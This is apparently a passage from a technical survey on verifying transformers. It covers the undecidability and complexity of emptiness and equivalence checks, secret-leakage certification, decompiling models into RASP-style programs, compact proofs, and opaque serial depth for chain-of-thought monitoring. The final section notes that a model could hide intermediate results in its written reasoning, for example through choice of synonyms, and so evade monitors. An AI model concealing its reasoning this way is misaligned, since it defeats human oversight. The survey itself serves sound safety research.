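If a second, small transformer can recognize Bad, checking the property becomes a question about a single transformer. The two can run in the same layers, each using its own entries in the vectors, with a final feed-forward step that accepts only if both do. The property holds if the combined transformer accepts no string. To compare two models, one checks for a string that exactly one of them accepts.

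An algorithm for checking emptiness would therefore let us check many kinds of properties. Checking such properties in general is at least as hard as checking emptiness, because emptiness is the special case where Bad contains every string.

The difficulty depends largely on how long the shortest accepted string can be. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. An accepted string is such a certificate for "this model accepts something" if it is short enough. NEXPTIME is the analogous class in which the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. EXPSPACE, which contains both classes, allows an exponential amount of memory. As with NC1, the complete problems of a class are the hardest in it.

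### Where no algorithm can exist

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that emptiness is undecidable for transformers with average hard attention, no masking, and position encodings that contain the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. Their proof uses a tiling problem, in which the task is to fill a triangle with given types of tiles, following rules about which tiles may be neighbors. The triangle's rows contain one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, and its first and last tiles are prescribed. Since each row can represent the memory of a Turing machine at one step, an algorithm that solved every such problem could decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

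A four-layer transformer can check a proposed tiling, written row by row as one string. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. In the third layer, three heads attend to the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a feed-forward network checks the rules. The fourth layer checks for violations anywhere in the string. The transformer therefore accepts some string if and only if the tiling problem has a solution. The construction also works with log precision.

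Much simpler transformers are undecidable too. As Sälzer and colleagues showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, transformers with exact arithmetic and no masking or position encodings can test polynomial equations in the numbers of symbols. Suppose such a transformer accepts a string with x a's and y b's if y is at least 1 and

x² = 61y² + 1.

The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest accepted string has almost two billion symbols. Polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers are called Diophantine equations, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide which of them have a solution. Emptiness is therefore undecidable for these transformers, even with only two attention layers. This holds for both average hard and softmax attention, and also with log precision.

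C-RASP programs cannot multiply counts, yet Yang and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that emptiness is undecidable for them as well. Their programs require the input string to spell out each multiplication. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

```
xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY
```

without the spaces. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks that y and Y alternate. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y, there must be equally many z's and Z's. The capital Z's are necessary because C-RASP always counts from the start of the string. They cancel the z's of earlier blocks, so each comparison measures only the latest block.

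Every Diophantine equation can be broken into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. The program checks these steps one after another and requires each variable to have the same value throughout. Two levels of nested counting are enough, so the result covers two-layer softmax transformers with causal masking whose attention sums have logarithmic precision.

Even though the problem is undecidable, an algorithm can search for violations by trying all strings in order of length. It will find an accepted string if there is one, but otherwise it never stops. No reliable proof system can prove "this model accepts nothing" for every model of which it is true. If one could, an algorithm could look for a proof and an accepted string at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. The problem would then be decidable, which contradicts the undecidability result.

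### Unique hard attention and the address counter

Emptiness is decidable for masked transformers with unique hard attention and no position encodings. One translates the weights into an LTL formula and the formula into a finite automaton, then looks for a path from the start state to an accepting state. However, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. This complexity comes from succinctness, which is how small a description one formalism allows compared with another that expresses the same language.

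Their example is a B-RASP program that accepts strings such as

```
0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … 1111b#
```

Each block consists of a four-bit address, a letter and a # sign. The addresses must run from 0000 to 1111 in order, and a rule determines which letters may follow one another. Every accepted string therefore has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 symbols in all.

A single attention operation checks the order of the addresses:

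```
next(i) := rightmost j [ j < i, #(j) ]  plusone(i, j) : 1
```

Earlier lines of the program copy the bits of each address to the # at the end of its block. At each #, the operation finds the previous # and tests whether the address has increased by one. Adding one to a binary number turns its last 0 into a 1 and every 1 after that into a 0, so 0011 becomes 0100. The test therefore needs only four cases, one for each bit that might be the last 0.

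With 20-bit addresses there are 20 cases of 20 bits each, so the test becomes about 25 times as long. The accepted strings have 1,048,576 blocks of 22 symbols, or more than 23 million symbols. An automaton for this language needs over 23 million states, because it can't visit the same state twice while reading its shortest accepted string. If it did, cutting out the part in between would give a shorter accepted string.

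The full construction places many rows of blocks one after another in a single string, and each row runs through all the addresses. A head can then attend to the most recent block with the same address, which is the block directly above when the rows are stacked. With rules for horizontal and vertical neighbors, the rows can represent successive steps of a Turing machine with 2ⁿ memory cells. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a machine that counts in binary from all 0s to all 1s, which takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps. The transformer's size grows only polynomially in n, but for n = 10 its shortest accepted string has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

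An automaton for such a language must be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. An LTL formula must be exponentially larger, because the shortest string that satisfies a formula is at most exponentially long in the formula's size. One attention head can find the matching address because an attention score compares two positions. LTL has no operator for this comparison, so the translation must treat each possible address as a separate case.

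Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that such a transformer can be translated into an LTL formula of at most exponential size. The values inside the transformer need only polynomially many bits, so the translation can list them all. The earlier translation through B-RASP could produce a formula of doubly exponential size. Checking whether an LTL formula is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in the formula's size, which gives the exponential memory bound for transformers. Translating a formula into a transformer increases the size only polynomially.

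Deciding whether two of these transformers are equivalent is also EXPSPACE-complete, while both problems take polynomial time for deterministic finite automata. A classical theorem shows that EXPSPACE-complete problems require exponential memory, so the hardness does not depend on an open question like P versus NP. For the weaker transformers that break ties toward the farthest position, emptiness is in NEXPTIME.

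### Fixed-precision softmax

Fixed precision also makes emptiness decidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange consider transformers with softmax or average hard attention and position encodings that repeat after some period. They prove that if such a transformer accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. With limited precision, attention cannot register everything in a very long string, so one can cut out pieces whose length is a multiple of the period without changing the answer. The length bound puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position encodings, the problem remains decidable and is NEXPTIME-hard, although the hardness proof uses average hard attention and may not carry over to softmax.

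*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang et al., 2026) studies C-RASP+, the "positive" fragment of C-RASP, which has the same expressive power as fixed-precision transformers. A C-RASP+ program can compare a count with a constant, as in #[a] ≥ 1000, but not with another count. The paper proves that deciding whether such a program accepts at least one string is NP-complete.

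If a C-RASP+ program accepts any strings, at least one of them has a short description as a power word, which writes repeated parts with exponents. This holds even when the shortest accepted string is exponentially long. For example, a program that requires exactly 2¹⁰⁰ a's needs only 101 binary digits to write that number. Counts in C-RASP+ never go down as the program reads the string, so a comparison between a count and a constant changes its truth value at most twice. Between these changes, the program behaves like a simple automaton that may repeat a few loops many times, and an exponent can record the number of repetitions.

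Short descriptions of this kind also exist for C-RASP programs that compare counts with each other but do not nest them. C-RASP therefore becomes undecidable at exactly two levels of counting.

The NP result applies to programs, not directly to weights. The known translation from a fixed-precision transformer to a C-RASP+ program can produce an exponentially larger program, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-size translation exists.

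| Model or program | Can an algorithm decide whether it accepts anything? | Length of the shortest accepted string |
|---|---|---|
| average hard attention, suitable position encodings, exact or log precision | no | no computable bound |
| average hard or softmax attention, no masking or position encodings, exact or log precision | no | no computable bound |
| C-RASP with two or more levels of counting | no | no computable bound |
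| masked unique hard attention, ties to the nearest, no position encodings | yes, EXPSPACE-complete | up to doubly exponential |
| masked unique hard attention, ties to the farthest, no position encodings | yes, in NEXPTIME | at most exponential |
| softmax or average hard attention, fixed precision, periodic position encodings | yes, in NEXPTIME | at most exponential |
| C-RASP+ | yes, NP-complete | up to exponential, but with a short description |

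### When short strings settle the longer ones

As explained earlier, two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent if they agree on all strings up to a certain length. The same test would work for other types of model if we knew a length N that was sufficient for all models up to a given size. Yang and colleagues build on a 2025 result by Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li that an algorithm can compute such an N if and only if equivalence is decidable. If N is computable, testing all strings up to that length decides equivalence. Conversely, if equivalence is decidable, an algorithm can go through the finitely many pairs of models up to a given size, pick out the non-equivalent pairs, find the shortest string that distinguishes each, and take the longest of these lengths as N.

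Because equivalence is undecidable for C-RASP, no algorithm can compute a length N such that comparing two programs on all strings up to N settles whether they are equivalent. The necessary length grows faster than any computable function. For fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, Yang and colleagues prove that an exponential length is enough and that some models require it. With roughly p bits per number, a one-layer transformer can recognize the strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 16, this transformer rejects every string of fewer than 65,536 symbols, so tests on those strings can't distinguish it from a model that rejects everything.

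The number of strings to test is then doubly exponential. Even with a two-letter alphabet and a maximum length of 100, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings. For C-RASP+, Zetzsche and colleagues reduce the number to a single exponential, because it is enough to test the strings with short descriptions as power words.

Henry and colleagues published their length bound C for fixed-precision transformers in October 2026. It is the smaller result of two formulas based on a transformer's dimensions. One formula contains the term v^(d+1), where v is the number of values that the number format can represent and d is the length of the vectors in each head. For a 16-bit format and d = 64, this term alone exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The other formula is the binomial coefficient

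(rL + s choose s),

where L is the number of layers, s is the number of symbols in the alphabet and r is a constant that depends on the number format. With two symbols, it grows only with the square of L. With 80 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would exceed 10²⁵⁰ even if r were 1.

Henry and colleagues also prove a statistical version. If two models disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings with up to K symbols, where K is somewhat larger than s · C, then they disagree on less than 3ε of the random strings up to any greater length. This is because random symbols eventually drive the automaton that tracks their disagreement into a state it cannot leave. The guaranteed chance of reaching such a state may be as low as s^(−C) at length C, but it is at least about one half at length s · C. Long random tests can therefore be far more informative than short ones, but they offer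 little protection against an adversary who can look for the rare strings on which the models differ.

### Checking up to a chosen length

The alternative is to check only inputs up to a chosen length n. This is decidable for every transformer that a computer can run, since one could try all the strings. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that deciding whether the transformer accepts any of these strings is NP-complete if running time is measured against n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in n. Both results are for average hard attention with position encodings.

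Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask whether any prompt from a bounded set makes a model reveal a secret. If someone supplies a leaking prompt, running the model confirms the leak. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, meaning that the opposite problem, deciding whether a leaking prompt exists, is NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, no certification method can provide a short, easily checked proof for every model that does not leak.

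This holds even for transformers with two global attention layers of one head each and log precision. In the proof, the weights encode a network of nodes and links, and the bits of the prompt divide the nodes into two groups. The first layer computes summaries for each possible link, and the second adds them up to test whether enough links run between the groups. Deciding whether such a division exists is MAX-CUT, an NP-complete problem.

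Certification takes polynomial time for some more restricted models. Suppose all layers except the last use local attention, so that each vector they produce depends on only the latest R tokens, and the last layer has one global head whose output directly decides between two answers. The head computes a quotient A/B, where B is positive, and the model gives the forbidden answer if β + A/B ≥ 0, or equivalently if βB + A ≥ 0, where β is a constant. Both A and B are sums over positions, so an algorithm can build the worst possible prompt from left to right, keeping only the highest total for each combination of the last R − 1 tokens. There are about a million combinations with a vocabulary of two tokens and R = 21, and 2.5 billion with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and R = 3.

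All this assumes the model's output is deterministic. If the model samples its tokens, it can be even harder to certify that the probability of a leak stays below a given limit for every prompt, because the probability for even one prompt may be a sum over exponentially many random outcomes.

Feng and Stiller also measured how much a partial check can miss. They fine-tuned the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on invented secrets and ran every prompt in a fixed set of 4,096 on each of 48 combinations of model and secret. Thirty leaked on at least one prompt. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would have found no leaks in 41% of those thirty. If only one prompt leaks, a tester has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

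Even a complete check covers only the chosen prompts. One combination passed on all 4,096 prompts, although a separate automated search had extracted its secret using other prompts. The same combination also leaked its secret on one of the 4,096 when the researchers ran them in batches of eight instead of one at a time.

Checking inputs only up to a fixed length can also miss behavior on longer ones. The transformer that recognizes strings with at least 65,536 a's accepts nothing of 65,535 symbols or fewer, so a search up to that length would find no accepted string. Since every deployed model has a maximum input length, a check up to that maximum would in principle be complete, and the undecidability theorems would no longer apply. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, too many to try one by one, so a complete check would have to exploit the model's structure.

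### Do worst cases matter for real models?

These hardness results describe worst cases, which are highly artificial. Engineers routinely use solvers on large instances of NP-complete problems, and they check hardware designs against LTL specifications even though that problem is even harder in theory. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore propose trying such methods on transformers. They note that their hardness proof needs transformers that encode enormous counters, and that types of transformer that cannot encode them may be easier to verify. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents an automatic method for checking C-RASP programs, although no such method can succeed on all of them.

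The theorems also apply only to methods that always give a correct answer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete, meaning they may fail to confirm a property that holds. The theorems do not rule out such a method succeeding on a particular model.

That is a good reason not to treat the theorems as proof that a given model is unverifiable, but it is weak evidence that large models can be verified. Solvers do well on hardware partly because engineers design circuits in separate, regular parts, and nobody has shown that trained weights have structure that solvers can use in the same way. Bergsträßer and colleagues acknowledge that verifying transformers remains largely infeasible, despite a decade of progress on tools for feed-forward networks.

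Guaranteeing a property does not always require analyzing the weights. Feng and Stiller mention a trusted filter that replaces any output flagged by a leak detector with a fixed safe reply. No prompt can then produce a flagged output, whatever the model computes, but the guarantee covers only leaks the detector recognizes.

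## Can a trained transformer be translated into a program that people and solvers can check?

One can look for a program that behaves like the network and verify that program instead of verifying the network's weights directly. If the programming language has exact rules, people can read the program and solvers can check it. The program may also be very short, like the seven-line C-RASP program for balanced brackets.

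Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, the ancestor of B-RASP and C-RASP, in 2021. For each position in a sequence, a RASP program selects which positions to read and aggregates their values, much like an attention layer. It also computes on each position separately, much like a feed-forward network. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues presented Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr's models use hard attention and, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), often have more layers than they need. They are good test cases for interpretability methods because the correct explanation is known in advance.

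In the same year, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen worked in the opposite direction in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricting a transformer during training so that its final weights always correspond to a program. Neither approach explains a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

### When a guarantee carries over

Suppose a solver has proved that a program P accepts no string from a forbidden set. The same is true of a model M if

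L(M) ⊆ L(P),

that is, if P accepts every string that M accepts. P may accept other strings too. To guarantee that M accepts every string from a required set, one needs the opposite inclusion, and equivalence provides both. In either case, someone has to prove a statement about the weights of M that covers every input. A surrogate therefore makes the property easier to check, but it leaves a second proof to do.

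### Checking C-RASP programs with a model checker

The first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs comes from Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*. They translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful verification tools. In Lustre, every variable is an endless stream with one value per time step. The expression `pre(x)` refers to the previous value of x, and `0 -> pre(x)` does the same but gives 0 at the first step. A C-RASP count becomes a running total. With 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, the brackets program becomes:

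```
opened     = (0 -> pre(opened)) + (if I = 0 then 1 else 0);
closed     = (0 -> pre(closed)) + (if I = 1 then 1 else 0);
violation  = opened < closed;
violations = (0 -> pre(violations)) + (if violation then 1 else 0);
out        = (violations = 0) and (opened = closed);
```

C-RASP programs read finite strings, so the translation adds an end marker followed by a filler symbol that repeats forever. To check that program A accepts only strings that program B accepts, Jiang and colleagues run both on the same input and state the property that whenever the end marker arrives, B accepted at the previous step if A did. For equivalence, both must have accepted or both rejected. The model checker Kind 2 then tries to prove that the property holds at every step for every input. If it finds a violation instead, it ​returns the input string as a counterexample.

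A model checker such as Kind 2 can cover infinitely many strings by induction. For example, one claim to prove is that every balanced string starts with an opening bracket. If the first symbol is a closing bracket, "violations" is 1 after the first step, and no later step can lower it. The model checker only has to check the first step and one general step. Since equivalence is undecidable for C-RASP, Kind 2 will sometimes find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

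### Learning a program from labeled strings

Jiang and colleagues also search for C-RASP programs that classify a set of labeled strings correctly. They use an extended C-RASP that can test a position's number modulo a constant and count within a fixed window. The search fixes the number of lines in advance and repeatedly makes a random change to one line, for example replacing "and" with "or". Each program has a score, and lower is better:

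1000 · (misclassified strings) + 200 · (unused lines) + 100 · (program size).

The search uses simulated annealing, which keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T mostly falls over time. With these weights, one misclassified string adds as much to the score as ten units of program size, so the program with the lowest score may still get some strings wrong.

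Two more procedures combine the search with Kind 2. Minimization looks for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. Constraint learning looks for a program that fits the labeled strings and accepts only strings that a given, looser program accepts. Whenever Kind 2 finds a counterexample, either procedure adds it to the training strings and continues searching. It returns a program only after Kind 2 has proved the equivalence or inclusion for strings of every length.

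The table shows 11 of the 22 test languages. Each search used 1,000 strings of up to 100 symbols, 200 of them held out for testing. Times are in seconds, and "failed" means the procedure found no suitable program within 300 seconds.

| Language | Test accuracy, search alone | Time, search alone | Time, minimization | Time, constraint learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced brackets | 99.5% | 4 | 69 | failed |
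| brackets nested at most 2 deep | 100% | 2 | 155 | 117 |
| brackets nested at most 3 deep | 98.0% | 2 | failed | failed |
| brackets nested at most 12 deep | 98.0% | 1 | failed | failed |
| a's, then b's | 100% | 25 | 55 | 19 |
| a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's | 100% | 80 | 131 | failed |
| contains an a immediately followed by b | 100% | 17 | 15 | 155 |
| contains an a | 92.5% | 5 | 15 | 62 |
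| contains an a, later a b, later a c | 100% | 59 | 138 | failed |
| MAJORITY | 100% | 6 | 25 | 70 |
| PARITY | 82.5% | 186 | not applicable | not applicable |

Of the 18 languages that C-RASP can express, the search alone classified all training and test strings correctly for 13. Minimization succeeded on 15 and constraint learning on 11. On PARITY and three other languages outside C-RASP, training accuracy was between 76% and 83%, which fits the theory.

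The programs come from labeled strings rather than a network's weights, and no transformer is involved. One could label the strings with a trained model's answers, but the resulting program would only be a hypothesis about that model, tested on 1,000 strings. Kind 2 can compare two programs, but not a program with a network. Jiang and colleagues point out that the known translations from weights to C-RASP work only for idealized transformers and can produce exponentially large programs.

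A proof of equivalence also shows that a program is correct only if the reference program is correct. In the paper's appendix, the program listed for "contains at least one a" counts b's, and the one for "at least as many a's as b's" tests the reverse. These are probably mix-ups of letters, and they are easy to spot in a five-line program. But any program that a model checker proved equivalent to one of these would have the same mistake.

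### Extracting programs from weights

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extracts Python programs from the Discrete Transformer, a network designed for this purpose. Its layers pass on separate numbers instead of vectors that mix many features. During training, its attention gradually hardens until each head copies from a single position. Statistical tests then determine what each head does, such as copying from the previous position or picking the largest recent value. Another program searches for a formula that matches each small feed-forward network, which typically has only two inputs.

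For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits x and y is 1, the extracted code simplifies to

x + y − 2xy.

The printed code computes about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which gives the same answers when rounded to a whole number. On 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs got every test case right after rounding. On the other four, they reached 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on a task involving division by three and 2% on simulating motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design gives up expressive power, because combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input grows.

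In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary transformers. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design in the usual way, with 1 to 4 layers, 1 to 4 heads per layer and vectors of length 16 to 256. They then translated the weights into D-RASP, a new dialect of RASP that keeps softmax attention.

Each input vector is a token's embedding plus a position encoding, so the translation can split an attention score into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one line of the program, containing a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions. People can interpret this table more easily than the entries of a vector. Information that takes different paths through the network gets separate variables. Huang and colleagues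 prove that the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer if layer normalization is linear.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. A one-layer model becomes a 56-line program, and a four-layer model becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. By the same formula, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

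Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program in stages without writing it out in full. They train a gate for each connection, with one penalty for keeping connections and another for changing the model's predictions. They also replace layer normalization with a linear operation and, where possible, replace learned tables and functions with simple named ones such as "the key equals the query". The 56-line and 16-million-line programs, both for finding the most frequent symbol in a string, shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens seen so far, use the averages as scores, and predict the symbol with the highest score.

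Another program, from a model trained to copy strings without repeated symbols, has two attention steps. The first labels every position with the symbol before it. The second finds the position whose label matches the current symbol and outputs the symbol at that position. To continue copying 14 23 6 9 after writing 23, the program finds the position labeled 23 and outputs 6. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, the induction head, in language models.

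### How often decompilation works

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of random test inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested both the models and the programs on inputs of up to 150. The table shows results for the best model on each task. A model "generalizes" if it is at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

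| Tasks | Model generalizes to longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithmic (copying, sorting, counting and others) | yes | 8 | 8 |
| algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| regular languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| regular languages | no | 3 | 0 |

This pattern suggests that transformers which generalize to longer inputs often do so by running a simple program. The link is weaker across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks and could decompile 56 of the 80. They could decompile seven of the ten models trained to copy strings with unique pairs of symbols, although all ten generalized. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, they could decompile two models, although none generalized.

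Even a successful decompilation shows only that the program agrees with the model on tested inputs, not that the two are equivalent. The translation is exact only if layer normalization is linear, and pruning then changes the program further. If a program never makes a certain error and matches the model on 90% of random inputs, the model could still make that error on the other 10%. Even 10,000 random tests without a disagreement would give only 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs, which for 150-bit strings could still be about 4 × 10⁴¹ inputs.

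Decompiled programs are also not yet ready for a solver. Huang and colleagues prove that a fragment of D-RASP without position variables is equivalent to C-RASP if intermediate results are rounded to a fixed number of bits. In principle, one could pass such a program to Kind 2. But the proof creates a separate C-RASP row for every possible value of every vector entry. Many decompiled programs also still contain learned functions, since named operations replaced only 19% of the feed-forward steps. To interpret the learned function in the program for brackets nested at most four deep, the researchers looked at its output on 11 sample inputs.

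Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They think the model may contain readable subprograms for individual tasks, but leave this question for later work.

### Circuits that a solver can check

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verifies the parts of a network that handle one narrow task. Interpretability researchers call these parts a circuit. A circuit in this sense is a selection of the network's components and connections, with all other connections cut, and is different from a Boolean circuit.

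The smallest experiments use a transformer with about 8,000 parameters on two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The model replaces softmax with sparsemax, which gives many positions a weight of exactly zero and is easier for solvers to handle. The circuit for quotes has three connections, and the circuit for brackets has six. Somani used a solver to search for an input on which a circuit and its reference program choose differently, and the solver proved that none exists.

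Trying all 128 inputs would have established the same thing. The solver is more useful for a second property, that small changes to the circuit's final vector r never change the decision, because this covers infinitely many vectors. Without a final normalization step, the score of token t is uₜ · r + bₜ, with fixed weights uₜ and bₜ. If every entry of r changes by at most ε, the lead of the chosen token y over t shrinks by at most

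ε · ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The decision is safe if the lead is larger than this for every competitor t. With Somani's original normalization step, the method was less reliable: after retraining, the solver could not settle the question for half the inputs. A model without normalization passed.

When a circuit was too complicated to give to a solver, Somani trained a small network to imitate it on a finite set of inputs, then used the solver to check a proposed program against the imitation. A program for tracking quotation marks agreed with all the example data, but the solver found a counterexample, the three-symbol input `! " !`, for which the program output a double quotation mark while the circuit and its imitation output a single one. For a program that counts brackets, the solver proved that it matched the imitation on every input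 in the set. This proof applies to the circuit itself only on inputs where someone has confirmed that the circuit and the imitation agree.

Somani also worked with a model the size of GPT-2 small. Circuits extracted from it typically failed on only a few new prompts. A 17-connection circuit for quotes was right on 511 of 512, and a circuit for brackets was right on all 512 only when it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani therefore removed the model's layer normalization, replaced selected attention heads with short programs, and retrained only the weights that take the programs' results as input. A three-connection circuit in the modified model then passed every check on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, in about 67 seconds.

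This guarantee is much narrower than a claim about GPT-2. It covers only the choice between a single and a double quotation mark, so the model might prefer some third token. It also covers only the circuit. With the installed programs switched off, the full model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other parts of the network do the same job. The full model agreed with the reference on all 1,280 prompts, but that is a test result, not part of the proof. The solver also found that the circuit fails on an input outside the set.

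### Proofs that use an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves a lower bound on the accuracy of the model itself, so it doesn't need to transfer a guarantee from a program to the network. It uses an explanation of the model's weights only to shorten the proof. If the explanation is wrong, the bound gets looser but remains true.

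Researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head, vectors of length 32, and no feed-forward network or layer normalization. All the models use the same method. The last position attends more to larger numbers, each increase of one multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4, and the head copies what it attends to.

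The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, the model is right on the input 5, 40, 12, 20 if it is right whenever the numbers other than 40 and 20 are all 5s and whenever they are all 12s. (The full argument also covers the order of the numbers and inputs that repeat the 40 or the 20.) The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, roughly 64³ cases, or about 260,000.

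Even shorter proofs treat small parts of the weights as noise and assume their worst-case effect. Suppose a proof needs a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without checking every combination of x, y and z. Adding the separate minimums of f and g gives a valid bound, but it is often far below the true minimum because the two minimums may use different values of y. If g depends mainly on y, moving its average over z into the first term before minimizing helps tighten the bound. In the table, this trick doubles the proven accuracy.

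| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also assume the worst about small terms, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| the same without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% bound takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. However, it bounds only the share of correct answers, and the proof does not rule out errors on about 790,000 inputs. A safety property that must hold on every input would need a bound of 100%.

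Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to extending their proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. Attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product is quite accurate. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gives a bound on the total error that is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the proof useless. The real errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

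*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for comparing explanations of the same model, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. It lists two follow-up papers that use them, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

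## How much serial computation can a model do without writing it down?

AI developers often have people or other models read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. This can only reveal reasoning that appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that some of the reasoning has to appear there if the task is hard enough. Information returns to the first layer only through written tokens, so a model must write down part of its work to do a task that takes more sequential steps than one pass allows.

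The argument needs a bound on how long a computation the model can do in one forward pass. The circuit theorems don't provide a usable one, because the constant in "constant depth" may be 50 or 50,000. The argument also needs the written text to mean what it appears to mean. A model could, for example, pass on intermediate results through its choice of synonyms without a reader noticing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide information in text undetectably, and expect that fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually work.

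*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easy-to-run check in which a language model rates whether the written reasoning is legible and whether it covers the expected steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose work is mainly about the bound on depth, consider such a check too weak to certify that text is interpretable.

### Counting the longest path

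Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. To define it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process of generating an answer as one circuit, with a copy of the network for every token. They mark the nodes that people can interpret, which for an ordinary transformer are the input and output tokens, and look for the longest path from one marked node to the next.

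Each gate in the circuit may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU or the exponential to one number. The depth of a function f is then

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f ( longest path in C ),

where the size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, a giant lookup table could replace the network. Taking the minimum makes the depth independent of how engineers happened to program the model. Nobody can find the minimum for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, so all the figures below are upper bounds.

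Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels of gates, because each level adds neighbors in pairs. Multiplying a matrix by a vector of 1,152 entries therefore takes 12 levels, one for the multiplications and 11 for the sums. Softmax over T positions takes 2 + log₂ T levels, one each for the exponentials and the division and log₂ T for the sum. The table applies these rules to one layer of Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google in which most layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens.

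| Step in one local layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| compute queries, keys and values | 12 |
| normalize queries and keys | 14 |
| add position information and rescale | 3 |
| compute attention scores | 9 |
| softmax over 512 positions | 11 |
| weighted sum of the values | 10 |
| output matrix of the attention step | 12 |
| feed-forward network | 28 |
| four normalizations of the full vector | 68 |
| add results to the existing vector, twice | 2 |
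| Total | 169 |

The model has 22 of these layers and four global layers, which attend to the whole input and have depth 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading the input token and scoring the next one add 48, for a total depth of 4,490. Doubling the input length adds only 8, because two sums in each global layer gain one level each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a calculator that computes such bounds from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results for the Gemma 3 models are 27% to 29% higher than the counts done by hand. For example, it may count the addition of a constant after a matrix product as a separate level, although that addition usually fits into the existing sum.

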